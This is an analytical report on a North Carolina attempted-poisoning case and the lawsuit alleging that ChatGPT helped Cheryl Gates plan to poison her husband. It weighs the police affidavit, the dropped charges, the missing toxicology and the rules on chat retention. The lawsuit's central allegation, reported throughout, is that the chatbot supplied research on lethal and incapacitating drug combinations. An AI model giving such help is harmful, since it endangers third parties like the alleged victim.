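# The Cheryl Gates poisoning case: the dropped criminal charges and the evidence in the lawsuit against OpenAI

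## The people, the dates and the two court cases

James Gates, of Charlotte, North Carolina, says that his wife, Cheryl Gates, tried to poison him in the summer of 2025. Charlotte police arrested her that October and charged her with attempted murder and with contaminating his drink. Prosecutors dropped both charges in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, and no court has convicted her of anything. In November 2026 James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had helped his wife plan the poisoning.

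North Carolina's criminal case against Cheryl Gates ended without a trial. James Gates's civil lawsuit against OpenAI is pending in San Francisco. A jury in the lawsuit could not convict or acquit Cheryl Gates, but it would probably have to decide what she did before deciding whether OpenAI bears any responsibility for it.

### The parties

Little about James Gates's life is on the public record. 96.1 WTTH's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) describes him as a cybersecurity professional. The article is a New Jersey radio station's summary of other outlets' reports and is tagged "ai-assisted", so this detail may be unreliable. He and Cheryl Gates married in 2015 and separated in August 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs*. The Charlotte station also reported a contentious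 custody dispute in which each accused the other of domestic violence.

NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) reports that Cheryl Gates's husband applied for custody of the couple's children on 8 October 2025. A magistrate issued the attempted murder warrant the same day. A parent who believed that his spouse had poisoned him would have good reason to seek custody at once. A parent in a custody fight also stands to gain if police charge the other parent, and a defence lawyer could have put that to him in front of a jury. Both points are inferences from the dates, and neither helps much in deciding whether his account is true.

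Cheryl Gates worked for the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools district as a pediatric occupational therapist, a job that involves helping children with everyday physical tasks. CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink* cites the local station WBTV for her job title, which WBTV found on a school website. The district told Fox News (2025) that it had suspended her with pay after the arrest. Police said the alleged events took place off school property and involved no student or teacher.

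The coverage includes almost nothing from Cheryl Gates's side. WSOC-TV's *Documents reveal CMS employee's alleged plot to kill ex-husband* reports that a lawyer for her asked the public to keep an open mind about the charges and said he was still getting up to speed on the case. WBTV reported that the court had appointed a public defender, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. When James Gates sued OpenAI a year later, a lawyer for her did not immediately answer a request for comment. James Gates has given his account to police, briefly to a WSOC-TV reporter, and at length in his lawsuit. So most of what the public can read about her conduct comes from her husband or from the police who investigated his report.

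Those police belong to the Domestic Violence Unit of the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department, which announced the arrest in *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025). The Mecklenburg County District Court's *Warrant for Arrest* (2025) lists the lead detective, Jennifer Bumgarner, as the complainant, the person who gave the sworn information behind the charges.

In North Carolina, police bring charges, but the district attorney decides whether to take them to trial. In April 2026, the district attorney for Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, was Spencer B. Merriweather III, according to a news release from his office (Mecklenburg County District Attorney's Office, 2026). His office declined to comment on the lawsuit.

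OpenAI was not a party to the criminal case. Its spokesperson said the company had banned "this user" and given information to law enforcement, in a statement printed in *US man sues OpenAI* in the Daily Pioneer, an Indian newspaper. The statement does not give the date of the ban or describe the information. The lawsuit blames GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*.

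### The dates

Police arrested Cheryl Gates twice within four days on different charges, and early news stories often treated the two arrests as one. Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink* (2025) distinguishes them using jail records, which list stalking and property damage charges for the first arrest and the poisoning charges for the second.

| Date | Event | Source |
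|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Offence date on the felony warrant | Mecklenburg County District Court |
| 12 July 2025 | First episode in which James Gates says a drink incapacitated him | NTD |
| August 2025 | The couple separate | WSOC-TV |
| 18 August 2025 | Second episode | NTD |
| September 2025 | James Gates finds a handwritten note listing substances | Daily Pioneer |
| 28 September 2025 | Date on which, police allege, Cheryl Gates put a tracking device on his vehicle | WSOC-TV |
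| 7 October 2025 | First arrest, for stalking and property damage, followed by release | CBS News |
| 8 October 2025 | A magistrate issues the felony warrant | Mecklenburg County District Court |
| 8 October 2025 | James Gates applies for custody | NTD |
| 10 October 2025 | Second arrest, for attempted murder and contaminating a drink | Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department |
| 13 October 2025 | The court denies bond | Court TV |
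| April 2026 | Prosecutors drop the felony case | Daily Pioneer |
| 5 November 2026 | James Gates sues OpenAI | Daily Pioneer |

The warrant gives the offence date as 8 July, which matches neither of the episodes that James Gates reported. It is, however, the first day of the period, 8 July to 29 September, in which police say Cheryl Gates used ChatGPT to research drugs. The detective may have dated the charge from the start of the alleged research. The date may also be approximate, since the warrant uses the standard phrase "on or about".

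The reports also leave unclear whether the couple lived together in July and August, which affects who could have reached his drinks. If they separated in August, the first episode happened while they were still married and living together, and the second happened close to the separation. But according to The Independent, police described them as living separately, and Fox News took that to be true at the time of the alleged poisoning.

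Accounts of the lawsuit also differ on when James Gates became suspicious. 96.1 WTTH put it in July, when he fell ill, whereas the Daily Pioneer put it in September, when he found the note. The date matters because suspecting poison in July would have given him a reason to keep the drink or see a doctor.

The police report number, 20250901-1614-03, may show when James Gates went to police. It looks like a date and time, 16:14 on 1 September 2025. If so, police opened their file about five weeks before the custody application, and he must have found the note that day if it prompted the report. The police release does not describe that first report, which could have concerned something else.

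The date of Cheryl Gates's final release from jail is not in the published coverage. She was free for a short time between the two arrests. The last report on her custody is from NTD, which found that she was still being held on 13 October, with no bond set and a hearing due on 30 October. She had presumably been released by the time prosecutors dropped the felony charges in April 2026, since the state could no longer hold her on them, but she may have been released months earlier. It is also unclear what happened to the stalking and property damage charges. Reports of the dismissal mention only the two felonies, but 96.1 WTTH reported in November 2026 that no criminal charges against her were pending.

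### How much weight each document can bear

Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from six kinds of document, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

The police release of 10 October 2025 is good evidence that detectives arrested Cheryl Gates that day and that she faced four charges. It is an unsworn public announcement of the arrest, and it contains no evidence that she committed any of the alleged offences.

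An arrest warrant is a court order that requires a finding of probable cause. A magistrate signed this one, a printed form, based on the detective's sworn statements. It carries only slightly more weight than the release, because the magistrate heard from one side. The warrant states each count in one sentence. The first accuses Cheryl Gates of attempting to kill James Gates with malice aforethought, and the second of contaminating his Celsius energy drink with prescription medications, intending a blackout or incapacitation. Neither specifies a drug or describes any evidence. The plea and verdict boxes on the published copy are blank.

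The evidence itself is in the affidavit, the investigator's sworn account of why she believed the charges. It describes the two episodes, the alleged ChatGPT research and the items police collected. An officer who knowingly lies in an affidavit risks prosecution. But an investigator writes an affidavit to justify a charge. She chooses what to include and can repeat what a witness told her, and no defence lawyer has yet questioned her on it.

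Reporters have not always distinguished the warrant from the affidavit. NTD attributed a passage about emails, ChatGPT and phone records to "the warrant", but the passage does not appear there and evidently comes from the affidavit. A magistrate did not necessarily endorse every detail that news stories attribute to the warrant.

The Daily Pioneer reported that court filings in Charlotte gave insufficient evidence as the reason for the dismissal. The dismissal notice, which a prosecutor files to end a case, shows what prosecutors thought they could prove. No judge or jury weighed the evidence, so the dismissal is not an acquittal or a finding of guilt or innocence.

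James Gates's complaint opens the civil case, *Gates v. OpenAI Inc.*, number CGC-26-641965, in the Superior Court for San Francisco County. Lawyers write complaints to present the plaintiff's case as strongly as they can, usually not under oath, and a court accepts them for filing without checking whether they are true. OpenAI will have the chance to deny each allegation, and James Gates will then have to prove the ones it denies.

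The chat screenshots are exhibits, meaning they are attached to the complaint. Unlike everything above, they let a reader see the exchanges themselves and not just a lawyer's description of them. But James Gates's side chose which exchanges to file, and the few screenshots are not the full chat log. A court has yet to decide whether they are authentic and whether a jury may see them.

The public can read the police release and the felony warrant online, but knows the affidavit, the dismissal notice, the complaint, the screenshots, the custody application and the separate stalking warrant through journalists' quotations and summaries. Law&Crime's *School therapist tried poisoning her ex* includes part of the stalking warrant. Some journalists relied on other outlets' reports. Fox News took the affidavit's contents from the New York Post, The Independent took them from People magazine and WBTV,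 and the Daily Pioneer acknowledged using other media reports for its story on the lawsuit.

The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence. A dozen outlets reported in October 2025 that police had found syringes and a capsule-filling kit, or that Cheryl Gates had researched lethal drugs, but they were mostly repeating one detective's affidavit. The November 2026 stories are likewise based on one complaint. Agreement among the articles shows that reporters copied these documents accurately, but it is not further evidence that the documents are right.

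### Three standards of proof

Police could charge Cheryl Gates, prosecutors could drop the case and her husband could still sue without contradicting one another, because the law requires different amounts of proof at different stages.

Probable cause is the lowest of the three standards and is enough for an arrest. It means reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, but an official does not have to think the person is more likely guilty than innocent.

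A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard in American law. Jurors who think a defendant is only probably guilty must acquit. Prosecutors consider this standard when deciding whether to continue a case. WSOC-TV's *Charges dismissed against former CMS teacher accused of indecent liberties with student* reports that the same district attorney's office explained an unrelated dismissal by citing "not enough corroborating evidence to convince a jury" to that standard. Prosecutors may find an accuser believable and still conclude that his word needs support from other evidence, such as a laboratory result or a medical record.

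Most civil claims need only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. If jurors think a disputed fact is about 70 per cent likely, the plaintiff in a civil trial has proved it, but jurors in a criminal trial would have to acquit if that fact were essential to the charge. James Gates could therefore persuade a San Francisco jury that his wife poisoned him, even with evidence that Charlotte prosecutors thought too weak for a conviction.

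The lower standard does not make his case easy. He has to meet it for every part of his claim, including OpenAI's responsibility, which the North Carolina prosecutors never had to consider. The standard also changes only how sure a jury must be. If nobody tested a drink or took a blood sample in the summer of 2025, the San Francisco lawsuit will lack that evidence, just as the Charlotte prosecution did.

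## James Gates's illness and the missing medical proof

James Gates says contaminated drinks made him ill on 12 July and again on 18 August 2025. He recovered. As far as the public record shows, no doctor examined him and no laboratory tested his drinks, blood or urine. The claim that someone poisoned him therefore depends heavily on his account of how he felt.

### The symptoms

The most detailed description of James Gates's illness is in his complaint against OpenAI, which he filed almost sixteen months after the first episode. According to The Daily Pioneer, the complaint lists heart trouble, extreme jitteriness, shooting pains in the abdomen, severe weakness and "confusion so profound he could not form coherent text messages". He fell ill suddenly after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home, according to an iHeartRadio article run by the radio station News Talk 550 KFYI.

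The complaint's term for the heart trouble is "cardiac symptoms", which could mean a racing pulse, an irregular heartbeat or chest pain. News reports do not specify which James Gates had or how long his illness lasted.

The list probably describes the July episode. KFYI dates the sudden illness to July, and the Daily Pioneer places it months before he found the handwritten note in September. Court TV reports that he alleges he was also poisoned on 18 August, but the coverage gives no separate symptoms for that date and does not identify what he drank. If the two illnesses were alike and each followed a drink at home, a passing stomach bug would be a poor explanation for both, but nobody outside the case can compare them without a description of the second.

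The text messages may be the most useful detail in the complaint. Any garbled messages James Gates sent on 12 July would carry a date and time, and the recipients could testify about them. They would be evidence that he was confused that day, recorded before he had any dispute with OpenAI and before he applied for custody, but they could not show what had confused him. No news report quotes such a message, and the complaint doesn't make clear whether he sent any.

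He gave a different account in October 2025. On the day of his wife's second arrest, he told a WSOC-TV reporter that the drink had tasted funny, so he took a sip and that was it. In another story, WSOC-TV reported that he had noticed odd-tasting drinks over the past few months and had often fallen ill. Frequent illness could mean repeated poisoning or an undiagnosed medical condition, and a doctor's examination might have helped to tell the two apart.

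### The "foreign controlled substance"

According to The Independent, the investigator's affidavit says James Gates gave police proof that he was incapacitated on the two dates and that his drink contained a "foreign controlled substance." The published extracts do not name the substance or mention a laboratory, although the wording suggests a laboratory finding.

The investigator probably meant something foreign to the drink that was also a controlled substance. Fox News's version of the phrase fits this reading because it puts a comma between the two adjectives. NTD prints them with a hyphen, as "foreign-controlled", which makes little sense. In American law a controlled substance is a drug whose possession and sale the government restricts because people may abuse it. Many prescription medicines are not controlled, so the term is narrower than the "prescription medications" in the warrant.

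An investigator could not ordinarily tell by looking at a drink that it contained a controlled substance. The detective might have had a test result, or James Gates might have found a pill with recognisable markings. She might also have used "controlled substance" loosely for any drug that did not belong there. The last explanation seems most likely, because a detective with a test result would have had strong reason to name the drug when asking for an attempted murder warrant. This inference is based on extracts, and the full affidavit could prove it wrong.

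It is also unclear what he handed over. Fox News reported that he "discovered" the substance in his drink. According to NTD's account of the affidavit, he provided evidence of it, which could mean anything from a can with liquid still in it to a photograph of residue or his own statement. A laboratory could have tested the liquid, but a photograph could rarely identify a drug, even if it showed that the drink looked wrong.

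### No treatment and no published test

James Gates did not go to hospital or seek medical treatment, according to the affidavit as reported by NTD. A sceptical juror would probably ask why, since many people with heart symptoms and severe confusion would call an ambulance. But some people wait for an illness to pass, and a badly confused person may not realise how ill he is. If his account is true, the other adult in the house in July may also have been the person who poisoned him. News reports do not include his explanation.

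Within days of the arrest, reporters noticed that medical details were missing. CBS News asked police whether James Gates had consumed the drink and what his condition was, but did not get an immediate answer. The Independent wrote that it was unclear which drugs the alleged poisoning involved, and Law&Crime wrote that the chemical was unclear. Police were still investigating, so a laboratory might have had a sample that they had not yet mentioned publicly.

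That explanation is harder to accept a year later, because neither the Daily Pioneer nor KFYI mentions a test result in its November 2026 report on the lawsuit. A positive test would have been among the strongest evidence James Gates's lawyers had. They would almost certainly have put it in the complaint, and reporters would probably have repeated it. Police could still have an unpublished negative or inconclusive result.

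KFYI reports that a lack of preserved physical evidence and medical documentation contributed to the decision to drop the criminal case. The article was written with AI assistance, so its wording calls for caution, but the report is consistent with the affidavit on the lack of treatment. The report is harder to reconcile with the affidavit's mention of evidence of a substance in the drink, unless that evidence was a photograph, a statement or a sample that no laboratory could use.

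### What medical records and tests could have shown

To prove that someone was poisoned with a drink, a lawyer has to show that the drink contained a harmful substance, that the person swallowed enough of it to cause harm, that it caused the illness, and that someone put it in the drink on purpose. Toxicology, the study of how poisons and drugs affect the body, can help prove the first three.

A test of the drink could reveal a drug that the manufacturer had not put there, but not who added it or whether James Gates drank it. A blood or urine test could show a drug in his body, but he might have taken it as medicine, so a laboratory would need to know what he was already taking. Finding the same unexplained drug in the can and in his blood would be far stronger evidence than either result alone. Investigators could also have compared that drug with the medications that police say they seized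 from the home, but they had no sample from the drink or from him.

Laboratories often begin with a quick screen for broad groups of drugs, which can give a false positive by reacting to a harmless substance. They then use a more precise method to identify the particular drug, and a court would want that second result. It would also want a chain of custody, a record of everyone who had held the sample since its collection. If a can had stood in a kitchen for weeks before police collected it, a defence lawyer could ask whether someone had added something to it.

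Medical records would have helped even if no laboratory had found a drug. A doctor or paramedic would have noted James Gates's pulse, his blood pressure and whether he could answer simple questions. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, might have documented the "cardiac symptoms" as an abnormal rhythm. The doctor would also have looked for more common causes, such as an infection or heart disease. The records would have included what Gates said about his illness before he found the note or went to police.

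Such evidence must be collected promptly because the body breaks down and removes drugs, symptoms pass, and people throw away empty cans. Someone who does not suspect poison has little reason to keep a drink that tasted odd.

### Why the symptoms cannot identify a poison

Many drugs, illnesses and ordinary foods can produce the symptoms in the complaint. Caffeine is an obvious possibility, since too much of it can cause jitteriness, a pounding heart and an upset stomach. Celsius is a caffeinated energy drink, and James Gates reportedly also drank sodas, many of which contain caffeine. Severe weakness and profound confusion are harder to attribute to a few energy drinks, so caffeine does not explain his account well if he remembers those symptoms correctly. A defence lawyer could still have used it to raise doubt about the other symptoms.

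A toxicologist could testify that James Gates's symptoms were consistent with a certain drug, but that would mean only that the drug could have caused them. On cross-examination, the toxicologist might have to agree that a dozen other things could have caused them too.

The date of the description also matters, because James Gates had read the note and at least some of the ChatGPT exchanges by the time he filed the complaint. Some of the substances that police say Cheryl Gates researched can affect the heart, so the complaint's cardiac symptoms may seem to match, but people who learn what a poison does can remember an old illness differently. A description that he gave to a friend in July 2025, or to police before they searched the chats, would be better evidence than the one he filed in November 2026.

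His medical records from before July 2025 could still help explain his symptoms. They might show that he had a heart condition or an anxiety disorder, that he took a medicine with similar side effects, or that none of these applied. OpenAI's lawyers will probably ask for the records, since he is seeking damages for physical harm and will have to prove an injury.

His account could still be true. American courts do not require a laboratory result to prove poisoning, and his testimony would be evidence. A civil jury that believed him could decide that he was probably poisoned, particularly if other evidence supported his account. A criminal jury would find it much harder to rule out every reasonable alternative based on remembered symptoms.

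### Do the accounts agree?

The accounts conflict most seriously on how much James Gates drank. In October 2025 he reportedly said that he took one sip of a drink that tasted wrong and "that was it". According to the affidavit, he was incapacitated on two dates, and the complaint describes a violent illness. A single sip could make someone very ill, but his remark suggests that he avoided the poison. He may have been talking about a different drink. WSOC-TV linked the remark to 8 July, the offence date on the warrant, which was four days before the first reported episode, and he did say that his drinks had tasted odd for months. He could have taken a sip on one day and finished a can on another, but this is only a guess because the published accounts do not describe a separate incident on 8 July. Lawyers for OpenAI could question him about the remark under oath.

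Reports also conflict on when he became suspicious, with KFYI giving July and the Daily Pioneer September. The Daily Pioneer is probably more reliable on this point, because it also reports that the complaint describes an illness "from an unknown cause". WSOC-TV's account of months of odd-tasting drinks fits either date, since he could have noticed the taste in July and recognized it as a warning only when he found the note.

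The warrant's mention of a blackout and the complaint's mention of jitteriness conflict less than they seem to. In the warrant, the Mecklenburg County District Court accuses Cheryl Gates of intending to cause a blackout or incapacitation, whereas the complaint describes what her husband says he felt. A drug can have effects that the person giving it did not expect. The warrant's wording also follows the name of the offence, which is contaminating a drink to make someone "mentally incapacitated or physically helpless", so the detective may not have meant it to describe James Gates's symptoms. Severe weakness and confusion would also count as incapacitation in the everyday sense. The two accounts still do not fit together completely, because a drug chosen to make a person black out would more often make him drowsy than jittery.

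The references to sodas and a Celsius energy drink are easy to reconcile, since James Gates may have had both the same day. The detective needed only one contaminated drink for the charge and had no reason to list any others. The difference would matter more at a trial. If Gates had several drinks before he fell ill and kept none of them, he cannot easily show that the Celsius was the cause.

The couple separated in August, so reports that they lived apart do not rule out that James Gates was drinking at home in July. The investigator wrote the affidavit in the autumn and may have been describing their living arrangements at that time.

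It is unclear whether the couple still shared a home at the time of the 18 August episode, because WSOC-TV gives only the month of their separation and the published accounts do not say where James Gates was that day. If either had already moved out, he would need to explain how his wife reached his drink. She might have had a key, visited to see the children, or left a contaminated can behind.

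## The handwritten note, the seized items and the digital records

James Gates told police he had been ill and gave them a handwritten note about poisons. Police say they then took equipment and medications from Cheryl Gates's workspace and traced her research through online records. Most of this evidence concerns what she knew and what she may have been planning, and much less of it concerns whether she put anything in a drink.

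### The note

According to the Daily Pioneer, James Gates's complaint describes a page listing substances and planned dosages, some of them marked "lethal". The page had two reminders at the top, "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT." An AI-assisted iHeartRadio article on the website of the Sacramento station V101.1 adds that the substances were prescription drugs and that his wife wrote the note.

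The Daily Pioneer dates the discovery of the note to September 2025, and V101.1 reports that police began investigating after James Gates contacted them with it. If the police report number records a visit on 1 September, he probably found the note that day, two weeks after his second illness, but this is an inference. The Mecklenburg County District Court's warrant has the same number, so the attempted murder charge evidently came from that file.

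No published report mentions a handwriting comparison, a fingerprint test or any other attempt to confirm who wrote the note, or when. Cheryl Gates's lawyers have not publicly admitted or disputed that she wrote it. The October 2025 articles that quote the affidavit do not mention a note, so the public knows of it only through a complaint her husband filed more than a year later. The affidavit may discuss it in a passage reporters did not quote.

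If she did write the note, proving it would probably not be difficult. Her husband of ten years could testify that he recognised her handwriting, and an expcould compare the page with other samples. Where he found the note also matters, but the news reports do not say. A page from her desk would be stronger evidence that she wrote it than one from a shared kitchen drawer.

The note's date would be harder to prove and may matter more. A note written in early July could be a plan for the drinks that James Gates says made him ill, but late August would be too late. The chat log might settle the date. If the substances and quantities in the note matched an answer from ChatGPT, the writer probably copied them down after that conversation, and the match would also link the note to the account.

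The note is evidence that its writer knew which amounts could kill. The reminders are also evidence of intent, because people rarely plan to erase harmless research. Privacy is a possible innocent reason for them, since the complaint alleges that Cheryl Gates believed her husband was spying on her, and someone with that fear might clear every conversation about her marriage. But the reminders reportedly appeared above a list of lethal dosages, which makes privacy a less convincing explanation.

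The word "lethal" is ambiguous. It could mark the dosages to use or the ones to avoid. Someone who wanted to make a man black out without killing him would need to know which amounts were fatal. That reading would fit the charge of contaminating a drink but not the charge of attempted murder, which requires an intent to kill. The writer could also have been worried about being poisoned herself. According to the complaint, Cheryl Gates explained some of her questions to ChatGPT that way. These are only possible readings, and her lawyers have not publicly offered any of them.

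### The items from her workspace

Police say they found syringes, medical droppers, scales, a capsule-filling kit and medications. According to the affidavit, as quoted by NTD, these were "within her work space at the residence". The affidavit also mentions "other evidence" without describing it. Police have not published an inventory of the search, so the public does not know which medications they seized or when.

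Together the items are evidence of means, because someone with this equipment could measure and prepare drugs. Each also has ordinary uses. A pediatric occupational therapist might keep droppers and needleless syringes for feeding exercises. People weigh food and parcels on scales, and some fill capsules with their own supplements. These are only possibilities, and her lawyers have not offered them as explanations. Finding everything in one workspace is more suspicious than finding any one item, especially if the same person wrote the note.

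Some of the equipment does not fit the charges well. The warrant concerns a contaminated energy drink, and a capsule-filling kit has no obvious use in contaminating a drink. The kit could have been intended for a different plan that nobody carried out, or for supplements. According to the affidavit, Cheryl Gates also researched drugs that could be injected, which would explain the syringes, but James Gates has not reported an injection.

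The medications could be the most important items on the list. If they matched the drugs on the note, prosecutors could argue that she had begun to collect what she needed, but her own prescriptions in normal quantities would prove little. Police could also have compared the pill count with pharmacy records, although missing pills would not show who had swallowed them.

A laboratory could have tested the droppers, syringes and scales for traces of drugs even without a sample of the drink. Cooking would not easily explain traces of a crushed prescription drug on a scale, but such traces would show only that someone had prepared the drug. No published report mentions such a test.

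It also matters who collected the items, because if James Gates had gathered any of them, a defence lawyer could have asked whether they had really come from Cheryl Gates's workspace. Fox News reports that authorities found them when they searched the home, as does *School therapist who allegedly spiked husband's energy drink using ChatGPT* (Roberts, 2025), an article for the food site FOODbible. The affidavit's sentence about the items leaves out who found them and says they were "collected and turned in as evidence". Officers use that phrase for depositing items in an evidence room, so the news reports are probably right.

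### Emails, messages and purchases

The affidavit cites email, ChatGPT, "Meta messages" and "Apple records". Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it is unclear from the published extracts which service the messages came from. "Apple records" is even vaguer, since Apple may hold a customer's purchase history, device backups and location data.

The detective wrote that investigators found from these records that Cheryl Gates had researched, purchased and "attempted to carry out her plan". A chat history can show research and an emailed receipt can show a purchase, but putting a drug in a drink leaves no such record unless the person writes about it or photographs it. The published extracts contain no message in which she admitted doing so. Such a message would have been the strongest evidence in the affidavit, and the detective would have had good reason to quote it. The claim of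 an attempt is therefore probably the detective's conclusion, drawn from the records and from James Gates's account of his illness, though the full affidavit could show otherwise.

The purchases could be better evidence than the research, because buying something is a step towards using it. Fox News reports that she allegedly bought materials for a plan to poison her husband, but the coverage does not identify them or give a date. A purchase in early July would fit his account of the first illness, while one in September would have come too late for either episode. Even a well-timed purchase might legally count only as preparation, which is not enough for an attempt.

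### The alleged research and its dates

Police allege that Cheryl Gates used ChatGPT to investigate "lethal and incapacitating prescription drug combinations", according to the affidavit quoted by The Independent. The affidavit also lists the effects of oleander, ricin and foxglove. Oleander and foxglove are poisonous garden plants, and ricin is a poison found in castor beans.

NTD, Fox News and Roberts date the research to between 8 July and 29 September 2025, and Court TV gives July to September. *Public school Karen accused of spiking her husband's energy drink*, an article on the entertainment site We Got This Covered, instead dates the start of the research to "late 2024". It attributes this to court documents it does not identify. The only outlet it cites for the contents of court papers is Law&Crime, whose article does not mention ChatGPT or 2024.

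The July date is almost certainly the one in the affidavit, and "late 2024" is probably a mistake. No published court document dates research into poisons as early as 2024. Cheryl Gates may well have been using ChatGPT that year, since the complaint describes routine questions about work and the household before she began discussing her marriage with it.

The alleged research began four days before James Gates's first reported illness and ended six weeks after his second. Anything Cheryl Gates looked up after 18 August could not have helped cause either illness, though it might show a plan to try again. The published extracts do not give the dates of her questions. A question about an incapacitating drug would be strong circumstantial evidence if she asked it on 10 July, two days before he says he fell ill, but much weaker evidence if she asked it in late September.

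If James Gates went to police on 1 September, the research continued for four weeks after that. Cheryl Gates may not have known about the investigation, or she may not have thought her questions were incriminating.

The plant poisons do not match the charge either. The warrant refers to prescription medications, and police did not accuse her of giving her husband oleander, ricin or foxglove. The published list of seized items includes no plants or castor beans. Research into them suggests an interest in poisons, and perhaps an intent to use one, but is not evidence that she had any.

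Prosecutors would also have had to show that she typed the questions herself. An account in her name would be strong evidence of that, and login times and device records could add to it. A defence lawyer might have pointed out that someone else in a shared home can type on a computer that is still logged in. No public evidence suggests that anyone else used her account.

### What clearing a conversation did in 2025

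Logging out of ChatGPT stops the next person at the same computer from opening the account and reading the saved chats, but it deletes nothing. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's account at once, and OpenAI normally erases its own copy within 30 days. Afterwards neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore the chat, according to the company's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

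For part of 2025, a court barred OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT output. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they argued that it was destroying chats they might need as evidence. In an *Order* (2025) dated 13 May, Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to remove. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney H. Stein, who left the order in force on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

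OpenAI's ongoing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025. The parties agreed to end it in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from most of Europe. OpenAI confirmed in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it was storing data from April to September 2025.

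The order in the copyright case was in force for nearly all of the alleged research, from 8 July to 26 September, and had lapsed for only the last three days, 27 to 29 September. Whether it covered a deleted chat depends on when the user deleted the chat, not when she wrote it. If Cheryl Gates deleted a chat on 12 July, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 11 August, three weeks before the apparent date of the police report, but because of the order it should have kept a copy. If she deleted the same chat on 29 September, after the order had lapsed, OpenAI could have erased it by 29 October unless police had asked for it in time.

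Chats that she deleted in the last month of the order are less certain to have survived. OpenAI had to keep whatever it had "already preserved and segregated" by 26 September, but it is unclear from the published documents whether it set a chat aside on the day of deletion or only when the 30 days ran out.

The order applied to free and paid personal accounts but not to ChatGPT Edu, the version sold to schools and universities. Cheryl Gates worked for a school district, but she was probably using a personal account, because she reportedly asked about her household and marriage as well as her work.

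Whoever wrote "clear all convos" may not have known that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats. VentureBeat reported that the company had kept them since mid-May but told users only on 5 June. The announcement came a month before the alleged research began, and many users would have missed it.

No published document shows whether Cheryl Gates deleted any chats, or whether police or OpenAI recovered them. The affidavit's dates suggest that investigators could read at least some conversations from as late as 29 September, and the lawsuit includes screenshots of some chats. These chats may have been recovered after she deleted them, or she may never have deleted them.

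### How police obtain chats

The published extracts do not show how the Charlotte detectives obtained the conversations. Police can read a suspect's chats without OpenAI's help if they have her unlocked phone or computer and legal authority to search it. They may also get copies from someone who has seen the account.

Police needed a search warrant or its equivalent to get a user's prompts and the answers from OpenAI itself, under the company's policy for police that applied throughout 2025 (OpenAI, 2024). A subpoena, a written demand for records that is easier to obtain than a warrant, was enough for details such as the user's name and payments. The request had to identify the account and the period that police wanted, and the company would supply only the data requested.

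Police who need time to obtain a warrant can first ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data. The company keeps the data for 90 days and will extend that for another 90. A request covers only what the company already holds, so one made in early September would have protected the chats Cheryl Gates had written by then, even if she deleted them after the copyright order lapsed. It would not have protected chats she wrote later. No published report mentions a preservation request.

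Police could probably also have used a warrant to get the deleted chats that OpenAI was keeping for the copyright case. OpenAI said it could use that data only for "meeting legal obligations", which include complying with a valid search warrant. This is an inference, since OpenAI's policy for police does not discuss these separately stored chats.

Requests of this kind were still unusual. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Riana Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, which became public that October. Federal agents in that case had to identify an unknown user from the text of his prompts. The Charlotte detectives had an easier task because they already had a suspect's name.

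OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of chats and other files from July to December 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, according to its report for that period. In the first half of 2026 it received 146 content requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The figures are not broken down by case, so they don't show whether Charlotte police sent a request.

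OpenAI may also give police data without a warrant in an emergency, to prevent a death or serious injury. Detectives who believed in September that James Gates was in danger could have made an emergency request. It would have been unlikely to succeed, since OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten such requests it received in that half-year.

### When OpenAI banned the account

OpenAI's only known comment on the account came after James Gates sued, when the company said it had banned the user and given information to police. That information could be the full chat log or just a name and billing details.

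OpenAI probably banned Cheryl Gates after the police inquiry began, although the statement mentions the ban first. Police had apparently opened their file four weeks before 29 September, when, according to the affidavit, she was still using ChatGPT. This inference assumes that the affidavit is right and that she used one account throughout.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI acted before detectives contacted it. The company might have found the conversations through its own monitoring or learned of them from a search warrant. Nothing in the coverage suggests that it alerted police, and according to V101.1, the investigation started with James Gates and the note. NTD asked OpenAI about the case in October 2025 but received no reply before publication.

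The reason for the ban could matter in the lawsuit. A ban based on OpenAI's own monitoring would show that the company had recognised a problem, and James Gates's lawyers would want to know how long that took. If the ban followed a police request, they could learn little from it about whether the company had noticed the conversations as they happened. OpenAI should have a record of the date and the reason, which the lawyers can ask it to produce.

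## The criminal charges and why prosecutors dropped them

Police charged Cheryl Gates with attempted first-degree murder, contaminating a drink, stalking and damaging property. The first two are felonies, and both depended on proof that she had put a drug in her husband's energy drink. Most of the evidence police described concerned planning. North Carolina's courts require more than planning for an attempt, and a defendant must come closer to completing the crime there than in many other states. This probably largely explains why prosecutors dropped the case.

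### Stalking and property damage

WSOC-TV reported that the stalking charge was a misdemeanour. The warrant quoted by Law&Crime accuses Cheryl Gates of harassing her husband "on more than one occasion" by placing a tracking device on his vehicle. News reports give only one date, 28 September 2025. Prosecutors might have treated a single placement as repeated harassment, because a device can report a car's position for days. A defence lawyer could have asked them to identify the other occasion.

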